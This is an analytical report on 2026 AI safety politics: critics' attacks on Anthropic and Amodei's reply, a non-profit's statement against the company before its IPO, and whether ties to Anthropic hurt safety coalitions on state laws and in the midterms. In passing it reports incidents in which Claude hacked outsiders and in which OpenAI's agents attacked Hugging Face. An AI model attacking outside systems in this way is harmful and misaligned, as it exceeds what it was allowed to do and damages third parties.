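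Cimino did not accept the case for licensing evaluators, but he said Anthropic was considering how to stop developers shopping around for a lenient one. He did not explain why Anthropic was circulating something weaker than a bipartisan bill already before the House.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin then widened his criticism, listing nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was. Four concerned its expansion: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and its announcement that Claude now led 26% of AI development tasks. Two were the February policy change and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that placed no binding limits on how the company used models internally. The others were the draft bill, a comment that nobody could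 "do safety from second place", and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

Dario Amodei wrote a long, polite reply. He praised Calvin's work and said something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. According to thezvi's summary, Amodei considered the expansion ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the draft bill better.

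Amodei's main answer was that Anthropic had made many choices that helped safety and cost it money. It had withheld its Mythos-class models from general release from February until June to strengthen their defences against misuse for cyberattacks, and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Its filters against biological weapons were so strict that biologists joked about them and competitors used the strictness to promote their own products. It had also refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies. He saw these choices as part of a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier pushes others to be more careful.

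The costs are evidence that Anthropic does not always put revenue first. They do not refute Calvin's complaint about the bill, since a company can be careful with its own models and still ask for a law that leaves less careful companies alone. thezvi also thought that circumstances had forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of Amodei's examples.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, released the three-sentence *MisAnthropic Statement*. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. It also accused the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it weakened its pledges and "lobbied for self-serving regulation". The signatories concluded that Anthropic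 was "not a safe AI company".

At least 80 people had signed the petition when The National published *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). They included Soares and Max Tegmark, but also Guillaume Verdon and George Hotz, two entrepreneurs who want faster AI development. Tim Estes, who chairs the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, thought such different people could sign partly because the text was vague enough for almost anyone to agree with. Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, acknowledged that the signatories disagreed on nearly everything else.

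Some of the critics had commercial interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face. According to The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep*, Hugging Face depends on open-weight models and signed the letter supporting them, which Anthropic had declined to sign.

The complaint about recursive self-improvement was the easiest to check against Anthropic's own documents. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the company's filing for its share offering described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about human extinction while boasting to investors about their "competitive advantage". A company can consistently believe that a technology is both dangerous and profitable,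 but investors reading about a virtuous cycle might not realise that Amodei had called two months earlier for the leading companies to slow down together.

In a separate release, the Center for AI Safety accused Anthropic of resisting SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act, and of privately supporting preemption. Exame called the history more complex, noting that Anthropic had said the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs and had later endorsed SB 53. The claim about preemption has had better support since October, because Anthropic had privately shared a draft that included preemption. But the company had said publicly in June that it could accept preemption in return for a strong federal law.

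Anthropic did not immediately answer The National's request for comment, and it seems to have published no reply to the statement. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that in September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, a spokesperson had claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy. That would not have satisfied critics who complained that Anthropic had weakened the policy. The IPO went ahead at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

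Not every critic of Anthropic signed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told Gizmodo that he found the wording too strong. Hendrycks told the same outlet that some organisations agreed in private but did not sign because they feared damaging relationships or losing funding. He had an interest in overstating his coalition's size, and Exame's account of his remarks does not name the organisations.

### Did the critics repeat the 2025 charge?

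The critics cited Anthropic's bill, its weaker pledges and its pursuit of self-improving AI, most of which came after David Sacks posted his accusation in October 2025. Neither the statement nor Calvin's and Bores's comments on the draft mention Sacks or his accusation.

Sacks and the autumn critics all thought that Anthropic used its reputation for caution to get rules that suited its business. In that sense, thezvi's complaint about the draft is also a capture argument. But Sacks thought Anthropic wanted burdensome rules that would keep competitors out, whereas thezvi and Calvin thought it wanted weak rules that would leave it alone.

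Anthropic's draft bill fits the critics' version better. It omits the FRONTIER Act's licensing and broad rule-making powers, which a company trying to burden its rivals would have had good reason to keep. It also would not create the approval queue that Sacks feared, because a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge to stop it. Compulsory evaluators would still be a fixed cost, as Sacks's supporters could point out, but a bill that Anthropic did not write includes the same cost.

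The phrase "self-serving regulation" in the statement could support either version. Verdon or Hotz could have signed the statement while meaning roughly what Sacks meant. The Center for AI Safety meant that Anthropic supports rules it can already meet and resists rules that would limit its plans. This criticism overlaps with the weaker form of the capture argument against SB 53.

Amodei's reply to Calvin also gave Sacks something to quote. Sacks had called Anthropic "principally responsible" for the state AI bills, and Amodei had not answered that claim in 2025. In the reply, a year later, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "played a key role in SB53 (and other state laws)" and had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. He was defending the company against people who thought it had done too little, and a key role is much less than principal responsibility, but Anthropic was now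 claiming credit for laws that Sacks had blamed on it.

People outside the safety groups continued to make arguments closer to Sacks's. In September, several experts told the Associated Press that talk of danger helped AI companies shape their own rules and attract investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said such talk also drew attention away from the military use of AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

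The front-group charge fared worse, because groups working for Anthropic would be unlikely to tell investors that it was unsafe just before its share offering. Bores's criticism is also hard to reconcile with the claim that Anthropic had "bought and sold" him, although he had lost his primary by then and no longer needed its supporters' money. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to both sides, instead described Anthropic's loyalists and its safety critics as two factions that both wanted a small elite to control AI but disagreed about whether Anthropic should be the one to build it.

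## Did closeness to Anthropic cost the coalitions laws, votes or allies?

There is no clear case of the coalitions losing a law, an election or an ally because of their ties to Anthropic. By November 2026 New York, Illinois and California had adopted AI safety laws that Anthropic supported, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had won a seat in Congress. The two possible exceptions are that New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act before signing it and that Alex Bores lost his primary after opponents called him Anthropic's candidate. But the governor gave a different reason for her changes, and nobody has isolated the effect of the Anthropic accusation on Bores's defeat.

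### What counts as a loss

A tie to Anthropic was a liability if it caused a measurable loss, such as a weaker bill, a sponsor who left, a lost election or lower public trust. Because bills often get weaker and candidates often lose for other reasons, there must be some evidence that the tie caused the loss. A legislator could say so, or a group with the tie could suffer a loss that similar groups without it did not.

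Amendments had already weakened SB 53 before David Sacks posted his accusation. They cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to the California State Assembly analysis. The accusation also cannot explain the defeat of AB 1064, a bill to keep harmful companion chatbots away from children, because Governor Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025, one day before Sacks's post. The veto date comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill.

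### Laws decided after the charge

The table covers four state laws that governors signed after the charge.

| Law | Outcome | Anthropic | Safety groups | Opponents' main arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, New York | Signed 19 December 2025, after the governor weakened it | Supported it at signing, but had not endorsed it earlier | Encode and the Secure AI Project backed it; some advocates criticised the changes | Patchwork of state rules |
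| SB 315, Illinois | Signed 6 July 2026 | Testified for it | The Secure AI Project supported it and helped amend it | Cost to start-ups; unclear audit standards |
| SB 813, California | Signed 9 September 2026 | Endorsed it | The Alliance for Secure AI supported it; Encode and the Secure AI Project wanted amendments | Patchwork of state rules; a commission too small for its task |
| AB 1405, California | Signed 9 September 2026 | Endorsed it | The Alliance for Secure AI supported it | California-only rules; an immature auditing industry |

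None of the arguments in the last column is that Anthropic sought the law for its own benefit. Someone may have made that accusation in a hearing or a private letter, since reporters and committee staff quote only a small part of what opponents say. But trade associations did not make it one of their most prominent arguments.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She had opened negotiations by proposing to replace the whole text with one almost identical to SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Bores and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, won back a requirement that developers report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, even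 if they only reasonably believe that one has occurred. They also won a new state office with broader authority over AI than its California equivalent.

The sponsors lost a ban on releasing unsafe models and a threshold based on the cost of computing. The threshold would have covered some Chinese companies and developers that raise billions from investors but sell very little. Some safety advocates thought the changes had considerably weakened the bill, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

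Hochul explained the changes in her approval message, writing that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). She may also have had other reasons. *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reported that a group of technology companies and universities had been running advertisements against the bill. The advertisements likely cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. The trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final version because it mostly matched California's law and so reduced "patchwork policy".

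Sacks's accusation could have reached lawmakers in New York's state capital through Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group that supported the bill, quotes the super PAC as intending to "generally align" with Sacks. But Leading the Future had taken that position before he accused Anthropic.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, California's law, may have hurt the sponsors for reasons unrelated to Sacks. Hochul used that law as her template three months after Anthropic endorsed it. Bores said afterwards that some people in the industry had been treating it as "the ceiling on AI safety". If legislators use Anthropic's position to judge how far a bill can reasonably go, as Leicht argued, its endorsement of a modest law in one state can make a stronger bill look extreme in another. This is speculative, since Hochul had an obvious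 reason to copy California's law whether or not Anthropic liked it, which is that companies operating in both states would rather follow one set of rules.

Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Anthropic's support came too late to help the stronger version of the bill. Its head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said that laws in two such large states "should inspire Congress to build on them", according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*.

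### Illinois

With SB 315, Illinois became the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law otherwise resembles those of California and New York. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project complained that AI companies were judging for themselves whether they kept their safety commitments, and he wanted an outside auditor to check.

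Opponents had a good opportunity to use the capture charge here, because Anthropic's involvement was public. The company testified for the bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, the state's emergency management agency and Senate Republicans shaped the amendments.

The opponents in that report talked about cost and clarity instead. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups called the American Innovators Network, said audits would be an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. TechNet's representative objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective decisions without national standards.

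Kudon repeated what Sacks's post said about start-ups but left out what it said about Anthropic's motives. His argument about lawyers is weak, because the audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to comply. He was more persuasive in warning that more companies would cross the threshold as the industry grew.

The split in Illinois lends the capture argument some support, because two of the leading AI companies testified for an audit requirement while a coalition of start-ups opposed it, roughly as George Stigler's theory of regulation would predict. But OpenAI's presence also made it harder to describe the bill as Anthropic's. OpenAI's Chris Lehane had told WIRED that the company's AI policy was now built around passing a series of similar state laws. Anyone who accused Anthropic of wanting SB 315 to hurt its competitors would have had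 to explain why its main competitor wanted it too.

### California

Committee staff treated Anthropic as an authority on auditing in their July 2026 analysis of SB 813. They called the company a "frequent advocate for safety-oriented AI development" and quoted at length from a 2024 Anthropic paper, Dario Amodei's June essay and the company's framework for federal law. They evidently did not think Anthropic's name would damage the bill. California agencies had also gained access to Claude, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), so the state was both Anthropic's customer and its regulator.

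SB 813 creates a commission to write standards for AI audits, while AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors and rules on their independence. Fathom, the non-profit that later supported the FRONTIER Act in Congress, sponsored SB 813. Encode said it would support SB 813 if the legislature could appoint some of the commission's members, and the bill's author agreed to give each chamber one appointment. Legislators had their own reason to like that amendment, but they would have been less likely to accept it from a group they saw as a front for Anthropic.

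The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could have the expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI. TechNet pointed to similar schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and predicted that companies would face incompatible rules. The Business Software Alliance objected to a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). LegiScan's *CA SB813* shows that the Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6.

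Gizmodo's article *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* came closest to the capture charge, pointing out that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the bills. The criticism has some merit because, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, neither law requires developers to have an audit. AI companies could easily approve of laws that mainly regulate auditors. But Gizmodo was criticising both companies, not just Anthropic, and much of the wider software industry opposed the bills.

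Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom ordered officials to carry them out about a year sooner. His order also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier companies. Amodei had proposed something very similar six days earlier. Newsom may have reached the idea independently, but its association with Anthropic evidently did not deter him.

### Republican legislators

Losing Republican support would have hurt the coalitions most in Congress. After the midterms, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties. Sacks spoke for a Republican White House, so any damage from his accusation should have appeared among Republicans first.

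Public First Action ran advertisements for Senator Marsha Blackburn in February 2026, which shows that it still wanted her as an ally. Because a candidate does not have to approve such advertisements, they are not evidence that she wanted the alliance. Her bill to put a White House framework into law gave her a reason to stay on good terms with both sides.

Josh Hawley of Missouri also kept backing AI rules. Two weeks after Sacks's post, he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors. But children's safety was the one subject on which the White House was willing to let states keep their laws, so the bill is weak evidence about whether Hawley would have sided with Anthropic's allies on catastrophic risk. It is unclear how he or Blackburn spoke about Anthropic after the charge.

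Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah is a better test, because her bill is closer to the safety groups' main concern. She introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks, and Public First supported her campaign, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV Profit. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship of Florida, had more reason to side with the industry, because Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for him. He still publicly supported state AI regulation.

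John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, complained that the first version of SB 315 would have let his next-door neighbour work as an auditor. His colleagues then helped amend the bill, and it passed by 52 votes to 5. Democrats held 40 of the chamber's 59 seats, so at least 12 Republicans must have voted for a bill that Anthropic had publicly supported and helped shape.

Republican support declined most clearly in the state legislators' letters against preemption, and Trump's endorsement of preemption is a more likely reason than the coalitions' closeness to Anthropic.

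### The midterm elections

Public First, the political network around Public First Action, said it had spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. They included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who was behind Colorado's AI law. Wiener's victory is some evidence against the idea that closeness to Anthropic was politically dangerous, since few legislators had a more visible connection with the company. But he was running in San Francisco, where a Democrat was almost certain to win and where attacks from the Trump administration probably help a candidate.

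Leading the Future had a higher win rate. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when Bloomberg published its count. Many of them were in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The worst defeat was that of Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) called her race the largest bet by AI super PACs in the general election. The difference between 10 of 17 and 41 of 48 is therefore better evidence of how each network chose its candidates than of what voters thought of Anthropic.

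The Democrats' victories also make it hard to isolate the effect of AI money. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reported that Democrats won in places where they usually lose, and that both networks had mostly stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credited anger about data centres with helping to shape some key races. That anger was directed more at the industry's electricity use and buildings than at anyone's safety policy.

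Leading the Future lost support from two donors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from the super PAC in October and said he would not give again. By comparison, no donor or candidate is known to have left Public First because of Anthropic.

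The election may have created a new problem for Anthropic's allies on the left. Many Democrats campaigned against technology companies in general, and Representative Greg Casar promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". Bores said that allying with "the worst parts of the AI industry" was "kryptonite for a campaign". His wording distinguished those parts from the rest of the industry, which was prudent because people connected to Anthropic had spent millions to support him. Other Democrats may not make that distinction, in which case a candidate could lose votes over an association with Anthropic, for reasons different from Sacks's.

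### What the polls measured

Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to the NBC exit poll from the November election. Exit polling also found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. The news reports citing these figures don't give the sample size or the full wording of the questions.

The 56% figure is surprising because AI ranked low among voters' concerns in the Blue Rose Research survey. People ranking a long list of issues have to weigh AI against the others, whereas voters asked about a single issue can call it important without ranking another lower. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as one worried about extinction.

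Neither result measures trust in Anthropic. To detect damage from the charge, a poll would have to ask about the company by name both before and after October 2025. Preferably it would also ask about OpenAI, because a fall in trust could reflect growing unease about the whole industry. Even if the charge hurt Anthropic's reputation, it might not have affected the safety groups, which most voters have probably never heard of.

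### Weighing the causes

State AI laws became somewhat stronger in the year after the charge. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, Illinois added compulsory audits, and California started regulating the auditors. If the charge had made state legislators wary of Anthropic's allies, the laws should have become weaker. The charge might still have slowed this progress, but something else had a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

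The security incidents of 2026 explain only part of the bills' success. Newsom cited "recent incidents" when he signed the California bills, and Gizmodo connected them with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But the Illinois legislature had passed SB 315 by the end of May, and Governor Pritzker signed it days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. His stated reason was that the federal government was unwilling to act. SB 813 had also passed the California Senate 31 to 7 before the attack. The incidents probably helped the bills through their last stages, but the bills already had broad support.

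Rising public concern fits the dates better because it built up throughout the year. OpenAI's decision to support state laws also fits them better, and it gave legislators a second large company to cite. Both explanations work even if the charge had no effect, although they could have hidden a small one. A legislator who disliked a bill's association with Anthropic might have voted for it anyway because voters were worried and OpenAI had approved it.

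The departures of Sacks and Sriram Krishnan from the White House are a weaker explanation. Both men still worked there when Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and Krishnan was still there when the Illinois Senate voted. Sacks also kept making the accusation after he left in March. His departure may have made it less risky for Republicans to ignore him, but Trump's order against state AI laws remained in force and gave them a much stronger reason for caution than Sacks's posts did.

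Comparing the groups also shows no sign of a penalty for closeness to Anthropic. Public First Action accepted the company's money and became one of the largest single-issue networks in the election. The Secure AI Project worked on the same Illinois amendments as Anthropic and got the law it wanted. The Guardrails Alliance, whose founders wanted to avoid depending on AI billionaires, did well too. It spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost.

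This comparison is rough because the groups were doing different jobs, and they are grouped by their dealings with Anthropic, not by whether the company's investors fund them. A better test would compare groups of similar size that lobby on the same bills, some funded by Anthropic's investors and some not, but it would require full donor lists.

Some allies broke with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, but their stated reason was its draft federal bill. Bores and Encode's Nathan Calvin criticised the company but kept backing AI regulation, so Anthropic lost support and the coalitions lost little.

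### Losses that leave no record

The coalitions may have lost support in ways that nobody announced. A Republican staff member might decline a meeting with Encode because of Sacks's accusation, a senator might decide against co-sponsoring a bill, or a conservative donor might give to a different cause. Campaigners may also have asked for less than they wanted because they expected opponents to call them Anthropic's agents. The resulting weaker bill would still appear as a success in the table above.

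These losses would be concentrated in Washington, where the White House had the most influence and no law comparable to the state ones had passed, so the state victories cannot rule them out. Lobbying disclosures and co-sponsor lists might reveal a change, for instance if Republicans who had worked with the Secure AI Project before October 2025 stopped co-sponsoring its bills but kept co-sponsoring those backed by conservative child-safety groups. Interviews with former congressional staff would be better evidence, because the staff could explain why a meeting never took place.

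A group that hoped for Anthropic's endorsement, or for money from its employees, might also have kept quiet about a policy it disliked. Dan Hendrycks said that some organisations were afraid to sign his statement against Anthropic. If he was right, they would be an example.
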